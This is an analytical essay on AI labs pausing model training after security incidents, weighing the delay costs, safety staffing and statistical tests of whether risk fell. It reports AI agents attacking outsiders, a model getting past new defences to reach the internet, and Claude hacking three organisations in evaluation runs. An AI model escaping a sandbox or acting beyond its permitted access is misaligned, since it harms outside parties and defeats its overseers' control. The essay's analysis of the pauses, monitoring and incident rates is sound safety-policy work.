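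Six weeks looks small compared with how much AI development has accelerated. If Anthropic improves its models twice as fast as a year ago, it now makes as much progress in a year as it would have made in 24 months at the old rate. Losing six weeks completely would reduce that to about 21 months. This comparison is rough because METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, but it suggests that Anthropic would still move much faster than it did in 2025, even with an occasional delay of this length.

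Some drawbacks continue after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the models being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, it could run those models only about 83 percent as much as before. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate tasks.

Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, a gain of nearly $200 billion at a valuation of around $1.3 trillion. Newly listed shares can jump for many reasons, so this hardly shows that delay is profitable, but it doesn't fit the idea that shareholders will punish any company that slows down.

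A longer halt could turn out differently. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that Altman told Fortune he would be willing to tell investors that OpenAI had to make a decision "extremely against your financial interest". A pause of 11 days or two weeks is only a weak test of that promise. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic. He thinks it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that its choices are sometimes forced in ways outsiders can't easily see.

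### Why did staff move when work stopped?

When the companies in these cases stopped some of their work, they put more people on safety. This does not show that safety investment and a pause are complements, because companies can increase both at once for other reasons.

The incidents are the most obvious common cause. A company whose agents have just attacked outsiders has good reason to stop what it was doing and to hire or reassign security engineers, whether or not the halt makes those engineers more productive. This could easily explain both decisions in August.

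A pause might also make it easier to staff safety work by leaving some people with nothing else to do. This probably explains why Anthropic's pretraining researchers could help with safeguards, but it doesn't explain the largest transfers. OpenAI's production engineers and Anthropic's product engineers mostly had other work that didn't depend on the paused training runs, and their managers moved them anyway.

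In November, reassigning people may have been partly a cause of the delay rather than a result of it. Anthropic had moved dozens of researchers before it announced the delay, so it didn't need a pause to reassign people. Moving more than 100 others off teams that build models could have made it hard to start a large training run on time. If so, the delay and the transfer were parts of one decision about how to use a limited number of skilled people.

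The way the pauses ended suggests that safety investment and pausing are substitutes. In August OpenAI waited until its new security requirements were in place, and in September until it had tested and repaired its defences. If it had assigned fewer engineers to this work, it would presumably have waited longer. Safety work also shortened the delay under the risk ceiling in Gan's model.

The pauses were short because most of the standards concerned sandboxes, network access and monitoring, which engineers can improve quickly. Altman told Fortune that no lab has solved alignment. If OpenAI had made solving alignment the condition for restarting, the August pause would still be going on, however many engineers the company had moved.

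### Did the risk fall?

The September incident is the closest thing to a test of the August work. Within weeks, a model got past the new defences and reached the internet, which suggests that the pause was too short or that OpenAI had missed something basic. But OpenAI says it contained the incident, and it stopped training straight away. In July, by contrast, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible.

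Better monitoring should lead to a faster response, but the two incidents differed too much in scale to tell how much of the improvement came from monitoring. A single model with limited access is much easier to contain than a large group of agents that has already attacked another company.

Anthropic's 18,000 repairs are even harder to interpret. They show that people did a great deal of work, and Amodei says that AI tools are finding similar numbers of flaws across the industry. The total doesn't measure how serious the flaws were or how many remain. A company that started with worse security would have had more repairs to report.

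The number of serious incidents per test run would be a better measure, but it takes a long time to collect. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Treat these as three independent incidents, and assume for simplicity that three per 141,000 was exactly the old rate. The chance of seeing none in another 141,000 runs at that rate would be

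exp(−3) ≈ 5%

Anthropic would need about 141,000 runs without an incident to be 95 percent confident that the incident rate had fallen, and about 282,000 to be equally confident that it had halved. Companies may run that many tests fairly quickly, but they would have to use similar tasks and models throughout, and by the time they finished they would probably want to release a stronger model. A pause of a few weeks can therefore be long enough for engineers to make repairs but too short to show that the repairs reduced the danger.

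Outside evaluators could at least check some of the repairs. In mid-November OpenAI announced that it was bringing in researchers from METR and Apollo Research, among others, to evaluate its models' safety independently. Even the companies' leaders lack this kind of information about their rivals. When an interviewer asked Altman that week whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he answered, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing."
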